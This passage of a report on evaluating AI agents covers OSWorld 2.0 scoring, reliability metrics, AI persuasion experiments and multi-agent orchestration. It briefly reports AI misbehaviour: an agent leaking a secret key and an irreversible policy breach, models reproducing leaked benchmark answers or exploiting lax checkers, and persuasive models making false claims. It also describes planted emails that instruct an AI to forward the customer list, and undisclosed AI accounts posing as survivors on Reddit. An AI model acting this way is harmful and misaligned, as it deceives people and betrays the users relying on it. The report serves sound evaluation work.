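*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's guide, find the right receipts among emails and bank records, and recover the employee's details from an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask about it.

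To make the test repeatable, Yuan and colleagues host 31 imitation websites, including a bank, an email service and a team chat. Scripts check the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. An AI judge decides about 12% of the total score, which covers questions such as whether an email suits its purpose.

Opus 4.8, the best model in the June 2026 paper, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks at a cost of about $72 each. Agents forgot conditions they had read earlier, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked and skipped the final check. Few of the failures came from clicking or coding. In the paper's analysis of task length, the two strongest models completed between 20% and 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and no model completed any that took longer than 163 minutes.

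The Center for AI Safety found no such decline on longer freelance projects. The two results may both be right, because the tasks in the two benchmarks are long for different reasons. A long OSWorld 2.0 task has many pieces of information that depend on one another. A freelance drawing may take a person days simply because drawing is slow.

### Full and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 reports two scores. Epoch AI defines binary accuracy as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied per task. Since the checkpoints carry different weights, *RSIAgent* (2026) writes the calculation in terms of a task score s between 0 and 1:

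- Partial = 100 × (the sum of all s) ÷ (the number of tasks)
- Binary = 100 × (the number of tasks with s = 1) ÷ (the number of tasks)

Suppose one agent does half of every task and another completes half the tasks but makes no progress on the others. Both get a partial score of 50%, but their binary scores are 0% and 50%. Partial scores help developers see whether a failed agent came close, but they can overstate how useful the agent is to an employee, who doesn't get 90% of the money for an expense claim that is 90% complete.

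In June, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8% in the same run. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a partial score of 72.6% for the company's new model. Comparing that 72.6% with Opus 4.8's completion rate instead of its partial score would make it seem that AI had become more than three times as good at using a computer in one summer.

Even 54.8% and 72.6% are not strictly comparable. OpenAI used the August release of the benchmark and ran only the 82 of the 108 tasks that work without internet access. According to Steel, a website that tracks benchmark results, the August release also changed tasks and grading. The table also includes results from *Computer Use*, a leaderboard by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark.

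| Model | Source of the score | Tasks | Partial | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | all 108, June release | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 82 offline, August release | 65.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | release not stated | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI | 82 offline, August release | 70.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, first entry | Snorkel AI | release not stated | 77.7% | 44.3% |
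| Claude Opus 5, second entry | Snorkel AI | release not stated | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 82 offline, August release | 72.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, as listed by Steel | August release, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

OpenAI gives no binary score for Astra, and nobody can work it out from the partial score. In the June paper, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, about 49%, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. Snorkel AI also lists two entries for Opus 5 that differ by 13 points, despite having the same effort and tool settings, and does not explain the gap. The share of tasks that models fully complete has clearly risen since June, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

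### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

One run per task doesn't show how reliable an agent is. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task from the same starting state and report either pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k.

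Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The estimates are then:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs and k is 4, there are 70 ways to choose four of the runs. Only two runs failed, so every choice includes at least one success, and pass@4 is 1 − 0/70, or 100%. Only 15 of the 70 choices consist entirely of successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

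Raising the 75% success rate to the fourth power, which gives 32%, is a method that overestimates on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an unlucky set lowers it. The formula avoids this bias, though eight runs still give only a rough estimate. For a whole benchmark, the tester applies the formula to each task and averages the results.

Pass@4, the share of tasks an AI solves at least once in four attempts, is a fair measure when someone can discard the failures. It suits a shop that asks for four advertisements and prints the best. It does not suit refunds, because the shop cannot send a customer four and then choose the correct one. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The 99.2% figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt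 worked.

GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the τ-bench shop tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was just under 25%. Yao and colleagues rightly treat this drop as evidence of inconsistency. But if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks almost every time and others almost never. If a trial showed which tasks it handled reliably, a shop owner could hand those over.

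### Why small errors matter in long tasks

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 13% chance of completing a 200-step task (0.99^200), if every error is fatal and errors occur independently. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 82%. A 200-step task is not an extreme case, since Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0 when it made one call at a time.

Real agents may do better because they can notice and fix mistakes. If an agent with a 1% error rate repairs half its errors, its chance of completing a 200-step task rises from 13% to 37%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance rises to 82%. Many errors, such as opening the wrong menu, also do no harm. Errors aren't independent either, and if they cluster in a few difficult tasks, the agent will complete more of the others than the simple calculation predicts. But one error can also cause more, since an agent that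 misreads a price early on may base every later decision on it.

Yuan and colleagues found that every model they examined spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from and repairing errors. They expect large gains from agents that check their own work more. This figure doesn't show how much each repair would help, but it fits the other evidence that agents skip verification.

Some mistakes also cannot be undone. In one τ-bench task, a customer wanted to exchange two items from an order. The policy said that the exchange tool works only once per order, but GPT-4o used it for the first item alone, so the second could no longer be exchanged. Payments and emails to suppliers cannot be undone either. A tester should therefore count mistakes on irreversible steps separately, because an agent that is careless only when browsing is much safer than one that is careless when paying.

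### When the test itself is wrong

A checker can reject correct work. When Yao and colleagues read 40 failed runs, they found that typing errors or ambiguous instructions in the tasks had caused four of them. In 2026 OpenAI audited two well-known tests of software repair, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and found faulty checkers in both. Faults like these limit scores regardless of ability, and they matter more as models approach the limit. If a tenth of the tasks reject every correct answer, an honest agent cannot score above 90%, and an agent that does has probably learned which answers the checkers accept.

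A checker can also accept bad work. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but the checker looks only at the places along the way, so an agent can pass with a driving route. To find such gaps, they wrote automatic tests of each checker, had two people complete every task independently, and then studied what several strong agents did. They rewrote or removed the tasks that failed this review.

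An agent can cause damage that the script doesn't check for. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent successfully uploaded a software project but published a secret access key with it. τ-bench catches unwanted changes to its database by comparing the whole database with the correct version, but a tester cannot specify the correct state of an entire computer. Yuan and colleagues therefore run safety checks on some of the tasks and report the results separately from the score.

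Once a benchmark is public, its tasks and solutions can end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a solution instead of solving the task, which is hard to detect. To check for this, Bandi and colleagues keep half of their tasks private and compare each model's scores on the two halves. OSWorld 2.0's tasks are public, as are recordings of agents attempting them.

OpenAI had the same worry about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI built a new version from flaws of the previous three months, and the scores fell to 39.0% and 5.5%. Leaks may not explain the whole drop, because the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. Still, anyone relying on the older test alone would have greatly overestimated how well both models do on new flaws.

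Finally, most of these environments contain nobody who wants the agent to fail. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) argues that capability benchmarks measure what an agent can do under ideal conditions, without conflicting information or false claims of authority. Baxi supports this mainly with his own earlier tests of fewer than ten models each. The claim is also too broad for OSWorld 2.0, where 39 tasks contain outdated or contradictory information, though an outdated record is easier to deal with than a person who is lying.

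An online shop receives false invoices, stolen card numbers and emails from people who pretend to be suppliers. Some messages may contain instructions written for the AI, such as telling it to forward the customer list. On OpenAI's internal benchmark of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra's misbehaviour rate was 2.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 22.0%, but outsiders cannot check the benchmark. A simpler test is to plant a supplier's email with new bank details in the inbox and fail any run in which the agent pays without checking the details.

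## Testing persuasion

Suleyman's second question is how well an AI can persuade people. An API accepts any correctly formatted order, but a human supplier can refuse a discount and a customer can leave without buying. Persuasion is harder to test than tool use because no database records whether someone changed their mind. The tester has to compare people the AI tried to persuade with similar people it left alone.

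### Choosing the outcome

A persuasion test can measure a stated opinion, a voting intention, a donation, a purchase or a concession in a negotiation, such as a supplier's lower price. Most experiments measure opinions because that is easiest, but a change of opinion in a survey may have no consequences. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a 100-point scale of support for a candidate will probably vote the same way as before.

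In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the 2024 US presidential race, about six minutes with an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI. That is about four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements in the two previous elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. These figures measure changes in what people said about the candidates. Researchers cannot check how anyone voted, because ballots are secret.

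Researchers can observe whether someone signs a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. An AI tried to get some participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group talked with an AI about something neutral. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails and pressed the button to sign. The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

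The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, and giving people facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. A strategy's effect on opinion did not correlate significantly with its effect on signing. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only eight strategies a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

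In a more convincing result from the same experiments, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An AI can therefore get someone to act without changing their mind, so a tester who cares about sales or donations has to measure those directly.

### A randomised trial

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI can increase support for a policy, and whether it does so better than a person. The trial has four steps:

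1. Every participant rates the policy from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each participant at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chats about a neutral topic.
3. Every participant rates the policy again straight after the conversation.
4. Every participant rates it once more several weeks later.

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. The tester can then estimate the effect with a subtraction:

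- effect = mean rating of the treated group − mean rating of the control group

If the AI group averages 62 afterwards and the neutral group 54, the AI's effect is 8 points. The neutral conversation matters because being asked twice may itself change people's ratings. If the group with human persuaders averages 59, the humans' effect is 5 points, 3 less than the AI's.

The tester should fix the number of participants in advance. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With the conventional 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is:

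- n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how widely they vary, and δ is the smallest effect the tester wants to detect. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 390 people per group, and a 2-point effect takes about 2,450.

Measuring the effect again later takes more participants. If 40% of a 5-point effect remains after a month, that is only 2 points, and a trial with 390 people per group would probably miss it, so the tester might report that the effect had vanished. Some participants also won't come back for the second measurement. Measuring actions often requires large groups too, because yes-or-no outcomes vary a lot. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of people who donate takes about 1,560 people per group.

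Adjusting for people's ratings from before the conversation reduces the required sample. If their first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 390 to about 140. Using human persuaders increases the required sample, because conversations with the same debater are not independent tests of human skill. If fifty debaters hold a thousand conversations, the analysis has to allow for differences between the debaters.

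### AI against human persuaders

The most demanding comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. It analysed 18,978 conversations in four experiments. Three of the experiments followed the design above, with ten UK policy questions and no label showing whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

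| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | none | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | the issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | about 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

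The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. The best individual debater was still an estimated 4 points behind the AI.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1) is unlikely to be due to chance. However,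 giving up part of an unexpected pound is easier than setting up a monthly payment.

Typing may also have put the humans at a disadvantage. They could not use their voice or face, paste in prepared answers or type while the other person was writing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive face to face, and that experienced salespeople or negotiators may do better than the groups tested. The result is more relevant to an online shop, which deals with most of its customers in writing, than to a courtroom.

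*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on questions with correct answers. People took a ten-question quiz for money while a persuader argued for one of two answers to each question, sometimes the wrong one. Human persuaders earned more when quiz takers followed their advice. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice 67.5% of the time and human persuaders' advice 59.9% of the time.

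Those percentages overstate the influence of Claude and the human persuaders, because people often knew the right answer already. A control group that took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that group, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when arguing for wrong answers, and humans lowered it by 7.8. When arguing for right answers, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points and humans raised it by 7.8. Claude had more influence than humans in both cases, and its lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers.

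A second experiment by Liu and colleagues found no significant overall advantage for another model, DeepSeek v3, though it misled people more often than humans had. The human comparison group came from the first experiment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Both models also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the humans did not. Claude started about 13 points ahead and lost about a point with each question. People who had confidently rejected a wrong answer from an AI followed its advice less often afterwards. This wariness would matter to a shop that depends on returning customers, but experiments with a single conversation cannot detect it.

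Earlier studies disagreed about whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled direct comparisons, attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. A claim that an AI "out-persuades humans" should therefore specify the people, the medium and the outcome.

### Speed, facts and falsehoods

In the contest with the debaters, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made the AI write short messages at a human pace. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

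Whether a tester should impose such limits depends on the claim being tested. They make sense in a comparison of argumentative skill. But a shop's AI could write at full speed, so a test that slowed it down would underestimate what it could achieve with customers.

An earlier study suggested that the volume of information mattered. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Prompting the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving it personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a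 small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. Testers should therefore publish the prompt and details of any extra training with the score.

On average, 16% of claims were inaccurate across all conditions. This rose to nearly 30% in the combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive. With the prompt that emphasised information, only 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

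The models did not seem to persuade people by lying. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. The falsehoods seem more like a side effect of making so many claims. They are still a problem for a tester because the audience does not notice them. In the later contest with human experts, participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost uncorrelated with the number of false claims the partner had made.

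A test that measures only changes in opinion can reward a system that makes inaccurate claims. The tester also needs fact-checkers and should report accuracy alongside the size of the effect. In a test involving a shop, any deception of a customer still fails the whole test.

### Buying a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to retail. Its 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, each chose a book from a real catalogue to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the books to treat as sponsored. When a search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the chatbot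 was instructed to promote them.

Participants could then exchange their book for $1. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the chatbots would make people more likely to keep the book, but between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. The chatbots could steer people towards a particular book, but did not make them more willing to give up a dollar for it. A shop owner could use such an AI to sell the product with the highest margin, but this experiment gives no reason to expect more sales overall. The experiment also had no human salespeople, so it cannot show whether the AI steered customers better than a good bookseller would.

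### Outside the experiment

Participants in these studies were paid. In the 2025 experiments on political opinions, they had to stay for at least two exchanges to receive their money, though most stayed longer. Outside a study, a voter can delete a campaign's message unread. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, includes the cost of getting people to take part. Using simulations built on survey experiments, it estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, but it finds ordinary campaigning much easier to scale up.

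CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American political campaigns experimenting with AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. To learn whether the messages changed any votes, a campaign would have to leave some voters, picked at random, uncontacted and compare them with the voters it texted. Counting replies isn't enough, because a reply doesn't show that a voter changed their vote.

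In the contests with human experts, each conversation also had only one persuader arguing for one side, and nobody answered the AI's claims. Outside these contests, voters hear from both parties and shoppers can read a competitor's advertisement, so two equally good AIs arguing opposite sides might largely cancel each other out. Persuaders who already know their audience may also have an advantage that the human experts lacked, since those experts were all strangers to the people they talked to.

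Much of the persuasive effect fades with time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the voter experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Fading matters more in an election, where a campaign needs people to remember an argument until they vote, than in a shop, which has its money once the customer pays unless the product is returned.

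Most of the evidence also comes from a narrow range of people and topics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut and colleagues, criticises earlier work for concentrating on public policy and on participants in the US and UK.

### Telling people that it is an AI

Early findings conflicted on whether people are harder to persuade when they know they are talking to a machine. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be much less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) measured changes in opinion among 1,601 Americans and found that the labels made no significant difference. People may think less of an argument labelled as AI-written but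 still be persuaded by it.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 UK adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Everyone talked with the same persuasive chatbot. Support for the policy it argued for rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

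The experiment had no neutral conversation, so some of each rise may come from asking people twice. This doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, which was the purpose of the experiment. The label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. Knowing what the chatbot was trying to do, however, made a large difference.

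The book experiment seems to show the opposite. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products and marked those books "Sponsored", and 55.5% of that group still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are also compatible with a fall of about 12 points. A "Sponsored" label is also a weaker warning than a copy of the chatbot's secret instructions. Testers who want to predict how an AI will do in a real shop should show participants the same notices that customers would see.

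### Consent

Telling people everything in advance would simplify consent, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result shows that it would also change what the test measures. Researchers have compromised in various ways. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner could be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Participants in the voter study knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). In the petition experiments, participants gave informed consent and the AI hid its purpose during the conversation, but the researchers explained the experiment to everyone at the end.

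Salvi and colleagues went further by letting participants choose again between the book and the dollar after learning which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot. The second choice gave the researchers a measure of regret. It also let participants reverse their decision, which is harder to do once a signature has gone to a campaign group.

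From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They did not ask the forum's users or moderators for permission, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The accounts posed as humans, and some claimed to be a sexual assault survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers later told the moderators, who made the experiment public in April 2025. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

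The researchers argued that the topic was important and that asking for permission would have made the experiment unrealistic. They were right about realism to some extent, because people on the forum were arguing about their own opinions in their own time, which a paid survey cannot reproduce. But the subjects could not refuse to take part, and some may have confided in an invented victim. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on the forum's users.

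A real shop raises the same problem, because its customers have not volunteered for research. The tester can let the AI sell honestly, tell customers that it is an AI, and run any experiment with hidden instructions only on volunteers.

### What AI companies test for

AI companies publish frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they will look for before releasing a model, but they disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked it alongside abilities such as hacking. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 and said it would address the risk through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it. Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. It covers models that someone could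 misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

The experiments above cannot show directly whether a model has reached such a threshold, because they measure the effect of one conversation. Large-scale harm also depends on how many people the AI reaches, how long the effect lasts and who argues back.

Some testers replace the human participants with another AI. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the model under test tries to change the vote of a second model playing a voter. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time. This method is cheap and puts nobody at risk, but OpenAI's o4-mini always played the voter, so the scores only measure how well each model can persuade o4-mini.

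## Testing whether a system can direct other AIs

Suleyman's third question, whether an AI can get other AIs to do things, covers two abilities. An AI that runs a shop needs to write clear briefs and check the work carefully when it gives the advertising to another AI that works for the same owner and follows instructions. It needs persuasion and some suspicion when it haggles with a supplier's AI, which is instructed to get the highest price. A system could manage the obedient AI very well and still pay the supplier too much.

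### How an orchestrator works

Suppose a shop's owner asks an orchestrator to launch a new water bottle. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the launch into smaller jobs, such as finding a supplier, arranging delivery and writing advertisements.
2. It briefs a worker for each job, stating the goal, the tools to use, the form of the answer and where the job ends.
3. It checks what each worker returns and sends back anything incomplete or doubtful.
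4. It resolves conflicts, for example when the advertisement promises delivery next week but the supplier needs six weeks.
5. It merges the results into one plan.

Each worker has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, so several workers can together read far more than one agent could. But each worker has only the information in its brief and whatever it finds itself. If the orchestrator omits the fact that the bottle isn't dishwasher-safe, the advertisement may claim that it is.

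Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early commercial example, which answers questions by searching the web. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan in a separate memory, in case the conversation outgrows the context window. It then starts several subagents, which search at the same time and report back. If their findings leave gaps, the lead agent can start more subagents.

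Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage without giving more detail, one studied the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent write more detailed instructions and gave it rules for how much effort to use, such as one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

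The team beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, but it also used many more tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams used about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens, and the 90.2% figure doesn't show how much came from good direction.

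### The fair comparison

To find out what the directing added, a tester has to give a single agent the same total compute, meaning the same amount of processing. The agent can spend it on one long attempt or on many separate attempts, from which the tester's software chooses the best. The figures in this example are invented:

| System | Compute | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one run | 1 unit | 40% |
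| The same agent, best of ten runs | 10 units | 58% |
| A team of ten, including the orchestrator | 10 units | 60% |

Of the 20-point gain between the first and last rows, 18 points come from having ten attempts and 2 from directing the other AIs. On a test of 100 tasks, a 2-point gap could easily be chance. A developer who published only those two rows could claim that teamwork had added all 20 points.

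The software has to choose the best run without seeing the answer key, as it would in practice. It can take a majority vote for short answers or ask an AI judge to compare answers that are whole documents. If it uses the answer key instead, the result is pass@10, and the comparison is unfair to the team.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, writes the same reasoning as an equation. Here the "best independent system" is the best one that costs no more than the team and in which no agent reads another's work:

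- team − single run = (team − best independent system) + (best independent system − single run)

The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of extra compute. In the invented example, 20 = 2 + 18, so coordination accounts for 2 and extra compute for 18. In practice nobody knows the best possible independent system, so testers use the best one available, which may overstate the effect of coordination.

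The team and the baseline don't need exactly equal budgets. If the team loses to a baseline with a smaller budget, coordination didn't help, but a win counts only if the baseline used at least as much as the team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this rule to results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run scored 67.0%, five agents that debated their answers scored 71.5%, and a simple vote among those agents' answers from before the debate scored 74.7%. The debate used a larger budget than the vote and lowered the score by about 3 points.

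Counting agents is also a poor way to match budgets, because agents in a debate have to read one another's messages. For K agents and T rounds, the number of independent attempts that would use the same number of tokens is:

- n = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt, and the prompt makes up the rest. The formula assumes that agents read only the previous round's messages. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompts, n is 20, so a fair comparison for that debate is a vote among 20 attempts rather than five.

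Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. A team had beaten a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared against a baseline that was allowed several attempts.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) reached a similar conclusion by giving one agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team 38.0%. Teams did better with only 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because 100 tokens are too few to produce useful reasoning.

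They explain the result with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then:

- I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a contract, for example, cannot reveal more about the delivery date than the contract does. But the theorem assumes that the single agent makes full use of everything it is given, which language models often fail to do with long texts. It also doesn't cover workers that find new information, such as a price on a supplier's website. This makes the theorem a good argument against having five agents discuss the same page, but a much weaker one against having five agents search different places.

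### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, an orchestrator directed the workers. In another, the agents debated as equals, and a third combined the two arrangements. In the fourth, the agents never communicated, and the software simply joined their answers together. The single agent got more rounds of work to make up for working alone.

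| Task | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best team of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Finding information online | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Working in a command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

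Financial analysis gained most because it divides naturally among agents. One can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations. In Minecraft, however, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. In an orchestrated team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

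Even in the finance result, the orchestrator contributed less than it seems to have. Agents that never communicated raised the score by 57% in relative terms, to about 55%. By this estimate, about 20 of the 28 points gained came from working in parallel and only 8 from coordination. Kim and colleagues also did not test a set-up that voted among several runs or chose the best one, and such a baseline might have closed more of the gap.

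Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits most of the coding and command-line results, but not the office tasks, where debating agents scored slightly higher than a single agent's 62.9%. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the researchers could no longer confirm the effect after allowing for having only six benchmarks. The 45% figure is therefore a reason to try a single agent first, but not a cut-off.

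In their experiments with mixed teams, those with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better on the online search tasks than those with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. A high team score may therefore reflect the workers' ability more than the orchestrator's. To compare two orchestrators, a tester should give both the same workers, tools and budget.

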